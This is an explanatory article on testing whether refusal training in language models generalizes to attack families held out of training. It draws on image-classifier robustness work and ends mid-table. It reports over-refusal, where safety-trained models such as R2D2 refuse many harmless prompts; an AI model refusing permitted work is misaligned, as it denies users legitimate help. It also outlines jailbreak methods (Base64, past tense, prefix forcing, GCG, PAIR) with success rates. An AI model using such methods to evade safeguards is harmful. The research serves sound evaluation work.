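# Held-out attack families: testing whether a language model's refusals generalize

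## What refusal training is and what a held-out attack test asks

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, in a stage called pretraining, and it also picks up knowledge that people can use to do harm, such as how to build a weapon or run a fraud. Before releasing a model, developers therefore give it refusal training, which is further training (fine-tuning), from example answers or from rewards, that teaches it to decline harmful requests.

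A refusal-trained model usually refuses a direct request, meaning a harmful request made in plain words. Models have often answered the same request when it was disguised, for example by translating it into a rare language or spelling it out in a code. Developers can add that disguise to the training data, and the model will then mostly refuse it, but this doesn't show whether the model has learned to recognize the harm or only that disguise. In a held-out attack test, the tester leaves a whole kind of disguise out of training, trains the model on the rest, and measures how often it still gives harmful answers to requests disguised in the omitted way.

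### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest form of refusal training is imitation. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's parameters until the refusal becomes its likely reply. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

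*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to refuse unsafe requests. A reasoning model received each request together with the written safety policy and an instruction to consult it. A second model filtered out the unsafe answers. The model being trained then learned to produce the remaining answers, and the reasoning behind them, from the request alone, without the policy. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for refusing correctly. The result is a binary rule, in which the model complies or refuses depending on the intent that the prompt reveals. This rule can be brittle. In one of the paper's examples, two prompts ask for the same technical data about igniting a pyrotechnic material, and o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full but refused the blunter one.

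For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness. A partial but harmless answer can therefore get a higher reward than a curt refusal. Tests need to account for this because an answer without an apology may now be safe.

Refusal training has to generalize, whatever method is used. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that nobody can put every rewording of every harmful request into the training data, so developers rely on the model to extend its refusals from a few examples of each harmful behavior.

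### Jailbreaks, and how to count them

A jailbreak rewrites a harmful request so that a model answers it when it would otherwise refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the rewriting as a transformation T, where the attacker submits T(P) instead of the harmful request P. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the answer counts as harmful by comparing it with P, since T(P) may look nothing like P. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls a jailbreak "a failure of invariance" because the model's behavior changes with the surface of the request even though the intent stays the same.

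The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack draws a harmful answer. If the attacker may try each request K times, one success in K is enough:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one harmful answer in K attempts) ÷ (all requests tested)

The success rate is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer. A test with 100 requests and 20 attempts at each yields up to 2,000 answers, but 88 harmful ones, each to a different request, are enough for a rate of 88%. More attempts can raise the rate but never lower it. If each of K attempts has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 5%, 20 attempts give 64%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60%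 over 90 attempts, though the attack itself is no better.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's attack on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded on 57% of requests with one attempt and on 88% with twenty. If every request had had the same 57% chance per attempt, twenty attempts would have broken practically all of them, so some requests must have been far harder than others. With enough attempts, even undisguised requests can have a high success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023, and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers very random. The success rate was 83%, compared with 31% in an earlier study that used the same requests with one answer each. Several of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, which inflates both figures. A held-out test therefore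 needs the same number of attempts for every kind of attack, and ideally for the direct requests too.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages with little training data and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the four versions worked. The success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 final answers they read from one of the three models, 31 only translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and attributes part of such disagreement to differing definitions of success.

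For held-out tests the awkward case is a judge whose errors depend on the disguise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single attempts. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 2% for both role-play and translation attacks, and the judge catches 95% of them in each case. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers to role-play attacks but 30% of the harmless, garbled answers to translation attacks, the measured rates would be about 7% and 31%. A tester who had trained the model on role play and held out translation would wrongly report that its refusals failed to generalize.

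### Splitting by prompt and splitting by family

An attack family is a set of attacks that disguise a request in the same way, such as by encoding it, translating it, or changing its tense. A held-out family is one that the tester keeps entirely out of training and uses only for testing. The broader that family is, the harder the test. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of choice. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts attacks by mechanism, on three levels from broad family down to single technique. Xu and colleagues use seven types, one of which includes both ciphers and translations. Training on ciphers and testing on translations therefore holds out a family under a scheme that separates the two, but not under Xu and colleagues' scheme.

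Machine-learning systems are usually tested with a random split. The tester shuffles the examples, trains on perhaps 90% of them and tests on the rest. The test prompts are then absent from the training set, but it still includes every attack family, often with the same template around a different request. A split by family puts each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The invented figures below show attack success rates, with one attempt per request, for a model before refusal training and after training on each kind of split.

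| Attack family | Before refusal training | Random split, all four families in training | Split by family, encoded text held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 62% | 2% | 2% |
| Persuasion | 55% | 3% | 3% |
| Translation | 48% | 1% | 2% |
| Encoded text | 51% | 2% | 47% |

On the random split, the model looks nearly finished. When encoded text is held out, training barely helps against that family; the figure is 47%, compared with 51% before training. Averaging the last column would give 13.5%, which looks like decent progress but hides the encoded-text result, which the test was meant to measure.

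*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports similar figures for a small classifier trained to detect prompt injection, meaning instructions that try to hijack an application built on a language model. The classifier detects attacks and doesn't refuse them, but the problem of splitting the data is the same. Its accuracy was 100% on a random split, where about 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages were held out of training. Labeling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0% on that test.

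### Coverage and generalizing robustness

Two hypotheses could explain a low success rate on familiar attacks. One is coverage, meaning that the model resists only the attack forms in its training data and their close variants. The other is generalizing robustness, meaning that it also resists forms unlike any in training. A random split cannot distinguish the two, since both predict a low rate, but their predictions differ for a family absent from training. Coverage predicts a success rate close to what the attack achieved before training, as in the 47% above. Generalizing robustness predicts a rate close to that of the trained families, so the same cell would have shown something like 3% or 5%.

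These are the two ends of a range, and one system can fall at different points on it for different families. Akhi's classifier caught 88.1% of the held-out attacks that split an instruction into pieces but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. A few training examples can also extend coverage. When Akhi added 24 examples of the two families to training, accuracy on a test made of the remaining attacks and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The classifier also improved on wordings and encodings that the 24 examples did not contain, so "close variants" can differ a fair amount from the training examples.

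*AttentionSwitch* (2026) is near the other end. It is a defense that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. When trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreak templates or machine-optimized strings of characters, it rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks. Training on three families of harmful examples, including the plain requests, gave 96.58%. If robustness came only from coverage, leaving out both kinds of disguise should have lowered the rate far more. These rates are averages over attacks, though, so the defense could still do poorly against one family.

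### Why the gaps arise

The most influential explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes: mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

Mismatched generalization happens when pretraining covers more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns from pretraining to follow instructions in forms that its safety training didn't include. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. With one attempt at each of 32 harmful requests, a Base64 attack succeeded on 34% with GPT-4 and 38% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 3%, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear because the model could not read the encoding. Such a low success rate doesn't show that the safety training worked, so testers add a comprehension check, which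 tests whether the model can answer harmless requests in the same form. A more capable model can also have more gaps, because it can follow instructions in more forms, unless its safety training broadens along with its abilities.

Competing objectives are a conflict among the things a model learns to do. Training rewards it for refusing, but also for following harmless instructions and for continuing a text in a likely way, and an attack can set these against each other. Wei and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would be unlikely. With one attempt per request, this succeeded on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable phrase.

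Either cause can produce a high attack success rate on a held-out family. In mismatched generalization, the model does not refuse because safety training did not cover that form of attack. With competing objectives, the model may well recognize that a request is harmful but answer anyway because something else in the prompt outweighs the refusal. We therefore cannot conclude from the success rate alone that the model failed to recognize the harm.

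Claude v1.3 is an early example of refusal training that covered some attacks but not others. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still builds on these causes, calling them a prominent hypothesis, but adds that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood.

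Models newer than those of 2023 still resist some attacks much better than others. Xu and colleagues found that one automated attack succeeded on 95% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 0% with OpenAI's o1-mini and 5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another attack, which hides the request inside an innocent-looking task, still succeeded on 68.5% of requests with o1-mini and 79.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both attacks may query a model repeatedly, so none of these are single-attempt rates.

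### The model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero on every attack family, including held-out ones. It would pass any test made only of attacks, but it would be useless because it would also refuse harmless requests, a fault called over-refusal. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, give the example of a model that refuses to answer a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

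Milder forms are a common side effect of training on attacks. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two small Llama 3 models on the disguised requests that most often broke them. With one answer per request, the attack success rate on a standard set of disguised requests fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. Refusal of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%, and refusal of ordinary harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%. Mixing an equal number of harmless lookalikes into the training data lowered refusal of such prompts to 30–72% but raised attack success by 2 to 6 percentage points.

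Akhi's 24 added examples had a similar drawback. On a fresh set of prompts in unfamiliar encodings, the classifier caught 96.0% of the malicious ones, up from 23.3%, but let through only 9.3% of the harmless ones, down from 92.0%. It had learned to treat encoded text itself as an attack. This shortcut was visible only because the test included benign twins, which are harmless requests in the same encodings. The detection rate on attacks alone would have looked like excellent generalization.

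## Image classifiers tested on distortions they were not trained on

Researchers developed the held-out design on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "black swan" or "espresso maker". An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels so that the classifier confidently names the wrong object while a person still sees the right one. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier throughout its training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Most studies then tested the classifier with the same attack used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected that real attackers change their methods. Online advertisers, for instance, alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads.

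### Eight attacks and a common score

Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers against 8 attacks, using photographs from 100 categories of ImageNet, a large labeled collection. Defenders usually trained on two of these attacks, L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity attack can change every color value, but none by more than a set amount ε (on a scale from 0 to 255). The L2 attack limits the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one, so it can change a few pixels a lot.

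They reserved the other six distortions for testing. L1 limits the sum of all the changes, Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters it in compressed form, Fog and Snow simulate weather, and Gabor covers it with patterned noise. An optimizer adjusted each distortion over 200 steps to push the classifier toward a randomly chosen wrong category. The test suite is called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen adversaries".

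Raw accuracies under these attacks are hard to compare because strength is measured differently for each. A strength of 8 means eight color levels for L-infinity, but for Elastic it limits how far pixels move. The choice of strengths can also decide the result. One classifier trained on L2 seemed to resist Elastic at small distortions but failed at large ones. In an earlier paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues deliberately picked a biased range of strengths, which made the L1 and Elastic attacks look stronger than they were. ImageNet-UA therefore uses six strengths per attack, from a range that starts where a trained classifier does about as well as on clean images and ends where its accuracy drops below 25% or the images confuse people.

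The score for one attack A, called UAR (unforeseen adversarial robustness), starts with the classifier's accuracy at each of the six strengths, added up. The tester then needs to know how well a defender could have done by preparing for A. At each strength this is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A achieves, called the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). The score divides one sum by the other:

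UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] ÷ [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

The division matters because the attacks remain unequal even after their strengths have been matched as closely as possible. At the top strength, classifiers trained on Fog label 64.7% of foggy images correctly, while those trained on JPEG label only 1.1% of JPEG-attacked images correctly. The six ATA values add up to 449.6 for Fog and 356.2 for JPEG. If a classifier averages 50% accuracy over the six strengths of each attack, its accuracies sum to 300 for each, so it scores 67 on Fog and 84 on JPEG. The same raw accuracy is a better result against JPEG because even classifiers trained on that attack do poorly against it.

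According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means that the classifier does about as well as a defense with prior knowledge of the attack. Even a classifier trained on A usually scores slightly below 100, because the denominator uses whichever classifier is best at each strength.

The overall held-out score, mUAR, is the mean over the six reserved attacks:

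mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] ÷ 6

### When harder training lowers held-out robustness

The main result comes from training on L-infinity at increasing strengths.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | UAR on L-infinity | mUAR on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, strength 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
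| L-infinity, strength 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, strength 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, strength 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, strength 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, strength 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Both scores rise up to strength 4. Between 4 and 16, the score on the trained attack rises from 72.1 to 89.1 while the held-out mean falls from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only with L-infinity would choose strength 16, even though the classifier trained at strength 4 does better on average against the other attacks. Kang and colleagues suggest that the harder training fits L-infinity distortions too closely and so generalizes less well.

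Part of the fall in mUAR between strengths 4 and 16 may occur because harder training makes the classifier worse at everything. Accuracy on clean images falls by the same proportion, about 11%. But lost accuracy can't explain why the best L2 classifier's held-out score is 13 points higher than that of the classifier trained on L-infinity at strength 16, because the L2 classifier is only slightly more accurate on clean images.

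The scores are consistent with partial generalization. Even the most heavily trained classifier has an mUAR of 31.8, well above the undefended classifier's 14.0, which is roughly where mUAR would have stayed if training had helped only against the attacks it covered. With full generalization, mUAR would have been close to the score on the trained attack. L2 training substantially improved robustness against every reserved attack except Fog, including some that look nothing like L2. Part of the gain in mUAR is less surprising because L1, one of the reserved attacks, is mathematically close to both training attacks.

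Training jointly on L-infinity and L2 attacks took twice as much computation as training on L2 alone but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, a data-augmentation method that mixes randomly altered copies of each image and uses no attacks, raised the mUAR of a standard classifier from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy.

The loss also appears with other training attacks. As Elastic training rose from strength 2 to 8, the UAR on Elastic rose from 68 to 91 and the UAR on L-infinity fell from 37 to 31. One reason may be that different attacks disrupt different features. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple two-category task. A classifier for this task can resist small pixel noise by relying on one strong feature, but a small shift or rotation can hide that feature among the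 others. It can resist shifts by ignoring every position the strong feature could move to, but it must then rely on weaker features, which pixel noise can corrupt. The proof covers only this artificial task, but it shows that the trade-off can occur even when training is done well.

These classifiers are old, and the paper's 2023 revision does not reproduce the clear decline seen in 2019 with harder L-infinity training. In the revision, which keeps the title *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues test with eight attacks, none of them of the L1, L2 or L-infinity type, and report plain average accuracy at one medium attack strength. Held-out accuracy rose from 6.4% to 7.9% to 10.0% as the L-infinity training strength increased from 2 to 4 to 8. This does not contradict the 2019 result, because the clear decline there began above a training strength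 of 8.

Their best result, 27.7%, came from DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels and without adversarial training. DINOv2 also seemed to resist L-infinity distortions somewhat, with 15.3% accuracy at strength 4, but a stronger search for distortions reduced that accuracy to zero. A held-out score can therefore be high only because the tester's search was too weak.

A classifier can also have a good average and still fail completely on one attack. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended classifiers on 9 attack types at 20 strengths each, again dividing accuracy by that of a classifier trained on the attack. The best average was 67.76 out of 100. When they scored each classifier by its worst attack, the best result was 3.30, which is below random guessing. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, and the decline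 came entirely from the elastic attack.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that robust classifiers still often overfit to one attack strength. Hou and Liu built a network that receives the strength as an extra input and trained it on a range of strengths. It matched or beat a set of specialized classifiers and worked at strengths absent from training. Holding out a strength is an easier test than holding out a whole attack family. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses the older design, training on L-infinity distortions and testing on other types.

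### Keeping the reserved attacks reserved

Kang and colleagues advise developers who plan to report mUAR against adversarial training on the six reserved attacks, but encourage it on any others. If a developer trains on Fog and Snow, those two scores measure only how well the classifier handles attacks it was trained on. Classifiers trained on a given attack can score above 80 on it, and often above 90, so a developer could raise the mean a great deal by training on more of the six, without making the classifier any safer against a new attack.

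Developers can also spoil the test by using the reserved attacks to choose a model. A developer who trains ten classifiers without those attacks and then releases the one with the highest mUAR has still used them, though less directly. Dai and colleagues count any attack that informs the choice of model as known to the defender. Kaufmann and colleagues make the 2019 advice a condition of the test and supply eleven other attacks for tuning defenses, so that developers don't need to use the eight test attacks.

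A public test suite becomes less informative as developers learn what does well on it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks classifiers with a fixed set of attacks, but also invites outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to particular defenses so that new defenses don't over-adapt to the set. Once developers have trained on a reserved attack, they need a new attack family for a held-out test.

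### A bound on the damage from an unforeseen attack

The experiments don't show when robustness should carry over, but Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) give a partial answer in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let S be the set of distortions that the defender trains on, and let T contain all of S plus some unforeseen distortions. Write L_S(f) for the expected loss (a measure of error) of classifier f when the attacker picks the worst distortion in S for each image, and L_T(f) for the same with T. The difference L_T(f) − L_S(f) is how much the expected loss rises when the attacker can also use distortions that the defender didn't train on.

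To bound it, they split the classifier into a part h that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a part g that turns the features into a category. They then define the variation of h over a set of distortions N:

V(h, N) = the average, over images x, of the largest distance ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ between any two versions x₁ and x₂ of x that N allows

If no distortion moves the features far, no distortion can change the answer much. The bound makes this precise:

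L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The bound assumes that g and the loss are both Lipschitz, meaning that these limits exist.

The defender can't compute V(h, T), because T is unknown. The paper therefore adds the assumption that there is an "expansion function" s, which rises steadily from s(0) = 0 and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h the defender might learn. The bound then becomes

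L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × s(V(h, S))

and the defender can lower the right-hand side by reducing variation over the known distortions alone.

The bound gives no guarantee unless the function s exists, and it does not always exist. For example, if S contains only the undistorted image, V(h, S) is zero for every h while V(h, T) can be large, so no s can satisfy the bound. The paper proves that s exists for linear features and L-infinity and L2 distortions, under a mild condition on the features. This has not been proved for neural networks. Measurements on 315 saved versions of a small network for each training attack were consistent with a simple linear s, but only for L-infinity and L2.

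Researchers tested the idea in practice by adding a penalty on variation to ordinary adversarial training. For a small classifier trained on L-infinity attacks, the penalty barely changed accuracy on that kind of attack, which was 47.5% without it and 48.8% with it. When the attacker could choose the worst of several kinds of distortion for each image, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.5% to 12.6%. Testing only on the attack used in training would have missed most of this improvement. The penalty also lowered accuracy on undistorted images from 82.8% to 72.9%.

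Dai and colleagues concede that the bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss on unforeseen attacks. Two years later, *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, still found little theoretical understanding of which other attacks a given defense will resist.

### What does not carry over to language

A tester can raise the strength of an image attack in steps by increasing ε, find where a trained classifier begins to fail, and pick six strengths accordingly. For language models, there is no agreed scale on which a translation into a rare language is stronger or weaker than a role-play scenario. The number of attempts measures the attacker's effort, not how far the disguise departs from the training data. Dai and colleagues define an attack's strength as the lowest error rate any model can achieve against it, which requires no adjustable setting like ε.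 Similarly, a tester could compute a comparable ratio for language models by training a second model on the held-out family, but would have no natural set of strengths to sum over.

It is harder to check that a disguised request keeps its meaning than that a distorted image keeps its label. The 2019 definition of an unforeseen attack requires that it leave the image's true label unchanged, and people can check this by looking. Kaufmann and colleagues had human raters label the images, and they got 91.2% of the distorted ones right, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones. Disguising a request can turn it into a different request. A question about how people once made something may be a question about history, and a poor translation may lose the harmful detail. If a model answers, the tester has to decide whether it failed to refuse a harmful request or whether the request was no longer harmful.

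The image tests also didn't need a comprehension check. A classifier that can't make out a distorted picture mislabels it and scores lower, whereas a language model that can't understand a request looks robust.

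## Language models trained on one kind of attack and tested on others

An attacker can change an image in tiny steps but not text, because a word either becomes another word or stays the same. Adversarial training of language models has therefore depended on slow searches for attack prompts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method that makes such a search practical during training, and tested the resulting model on many attacks not used in that training. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but few experiments since have reported results for so many separate attacks.

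### How R2D2 trains a model

The training attack is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It adds a string of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, to the end of a harmful request. It then improves the string step by step to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen agreeable phrase. One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on a high-end processor, which is too slow to build new attacks for every training step.

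R2D2 instead maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts and keeps improving them throughout training as the model learns to resist them. At each training step, it draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on them against the current model, and then updates the model's parameters using the improved prompts. Every 50 steps, it resets a random fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The full 500-step run took 16 hours on eight processors.

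Let x be an attack prompt, t the harmful opening that the attack aims for, and r a fixed refusal. If p(t | x) is the probability that the model answers x with t, training lowers the sum

total loss = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_chat

The first term pushes the model away from the harmful opening. With natural logarithms, it is about 2.3 when the model gives that opening a probability of 90%, and about 0.01 when the probability is 1%. The model could avoid that opening by choosing another harmful one, so the second term pulls it toward the refusal. The third term, L_chat, is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations. It preserves the model's general ability and discourages it from refusing everything.

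A model could meet this objective by learning to refuse the harmful request that comes before the string, or by learning to refuse whenever a strange string appears, since ordinary conversations rarely contain one. Only tests with other prompts can show which it learned.

### Which attacks R2D2 resists

Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 from Mistral 7B, an open model without chat training. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base but not trained to avoid harmful answers. They also compared R2D2 with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained on several rounds of attacks written by people. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2 and 31.8% against Llama 2.

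The full results cover 400 requests and differ slightly from those two figures. Each rate below counts one answer per finished attack prompt, although search attacks such as GCG and PAIR try many versions of a prompt before they finish.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG (used in training) | Adds an optimized string | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
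| PEZ | Adds a string found by another method | 62.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| AutoPrompt | Adds a string found by another method | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Human jailbreaks | Inserts it into a template written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves such templates automatically | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAP | Rewords it persuasively | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites it, using the target's replies | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
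| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

GCG succeeded 92% less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr, but PAIR succeeded only 18% less often and TAP only 9% less often. Llama 2 was far weaker than R2D2 against GCG but far stronger against PAIR and TAP. Each model did relatively well against attacks like those its developers had used, as we would expect if robustness depends on which attacks the developers covered, although the two models differ in many other ways.

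The success rate of direct requests, which contain no strange strings, fell from 65.8% to 14.2%, so R2D2 learned more than just to react to such strings. It also resists some attacks written in readable English, since the success rates of the human templates and AutoDAN fell by more than three quarters.

A better explanation may be that R2D2 learned to refuse harmful requests in roughly their original words, regardless of the surrounding text. GCG adds a string to the request and a human template puts other text around it, but both keep its original wording. PAP, PAIR and TAP change the wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later reported that R2D2 failed on requests rewritten in the past tense, which fits this explanation.

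Feedback from the target also helps attacks succeed. When a language model wrote attack prompts without feedback, only 7.2% of them succeeded against R2D2. When it could build on the examples that made a harmful reply most likely, the rate was 43.5%. But an attacker doesn't always need feedback from R2D2 itself, since prompts that TAP had developed against GPT-4 succeeded 54.3% of the time when Mazeika and colleagues reused them on R2D2.

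R2D2's robustness also varied with the type of request. When requests were made directly, with no disguise, short, self-contained ones succeeded 1% of the time. Those that came with a passage of background material, such as a profile of the person to be deceived, succeeded 48% of the time. A low benchmark average can hide such a gap even when the tester reports every attack separately.

Every attack did worse against R2D2 than against Zephyr, so Mazeika and colleagues credited adversarial training with broad robustness. But they also suggested that training may need to include several diverse attacks for the robustness to generalize.

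Some of R2D2's improvement on untrained attacks may come from over-refusal, meaning that it also refuses many harmless prompts. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a conversation benchmark used to check its general ability, compared with 6.5 for another chat version of Mistral 7B, but that benchmark does not measure over-refusal. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced a later training method, tested R2D2 on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. R2D2 answered 33.6% of them, and Zephyr answered 98.8%.

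When the same study reran PAIR against R2D2, the attack succeeded on 7.5% of 40 HarmBench requests but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from another collection. HarmBench reported 48.0%, which lies between the two. The gap between GCG and PAIR in the table is therefore real for the requests used there, but its size could be quite different for another set.

### A new variant or a new family

R2D2 was not trained on PEZ, AutoPrompt or PAIR, but PAIR is a harder test than the other two because it belongs to a different family from the one R2D2 trained on. PEZ and AutoPrompt are new variants of that family, because they still attach a string to the request, although they find the string by other methods.

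*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly adapt their defenses after seeing a few examples. In its main test, the defender sees one successful example from each of six attack strategies. A language model then makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the example with other harmful requests. The strongest defense uses these imitations to fine-tune an input classifier, a separate model that reads each prompt and can block it before it reaches the main model. The main model's own refusals did not change, so the results apply to the filter.

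The paper reports that this defense cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks from the six strategies, and by more than 15 on "out-of-distribution" attacks. These factors agree with the reductions of 99.6% and 93.6% given elsewhere in the paper, which leave 0.4% (one in 250) and 6.4% (about one in 16) of the original successes. The remaining share was 16 times larger for the out-of-distribution attacks.

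Peng and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" narrowly, to mean an "unseen variant" of a strategy that the defender has already observed. For ciphers, the known attacks used the Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. For attacks that hide the request inside a task, the known tasks were completing a table or a computer program, and the unseen one was completing a paragraph. For attacks that fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, the unseen variant used more examples.

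The variant least like the training attacks may be the altered version of Crescendo, a strategy that gradually leads a conversation toward a forbidden subject. The altered version also encodes the attacker's messages. But the classifier had already been trained on both Crescendo and encoded text, which appeared in the cipher examples. To test a new family, the defender would have to train the classifier without any ciphers and then test it on Morse code. The factor of 15 is good evidence of robustness to new variants, but little evidence of robustness to new families.

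A defense can greatly reduce the success of known attacks without recognizing what makes a request harmful. One of the weaker defenses filters prompts with regular expressions (patterns of characters) written by a language model. After one example per strategy, these filters also cut the success of new attacks from the known strategies by a factor of more than 15. When the attacks changed, the filters lost considerably more of their advantage than the classifier did, so testing on variants does distinguish better defenses from worse ones. However, a defense can still pass such a test because its training examples were varied enough to include something similar.

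The imitations seem to have provided much of that variety. The classifier's average attack success rate over known and altered attacks was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set. In effect, Peng and colleagues deliberately widened the coverage. This suits their aim, because a developer who responds to attacks after they appear doesn't need to have anticipated the whole family.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) left whole attack families out of a filter's training, and the filter still detected 99.98% of attacks on average. However, every family in the test had the same goal of extracting an application's hidden instructions.

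### Mixing two kinds of training attack

*MixAT* follows the suggestion to train on more than one kind of attack. The first is PAP, in which a language model rewords a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The second comes from the work on images. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. During training, an optimizer can shift those numbers directly to make a harmful answer more likely. This takes much less computation than searching for strings, but the shifted numbers generally match no real token, so a user could not type such an attack.

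The method combines the two by shifting the embeddings of the reworded request. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of request x, the training attacks are

{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}

where δ is the shift and ε limits its L2 size, as in the image attacks. With the default setting, about half the training batches use rewordings and the others apply the shift to the plain request.

The table gives attack success rates for Zephyr 7B on 40 HarmBench requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the attacks worked, including the direct request, so each request gets more attempts than in the other columns.

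| Training | PAP | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Human jailbreaks | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
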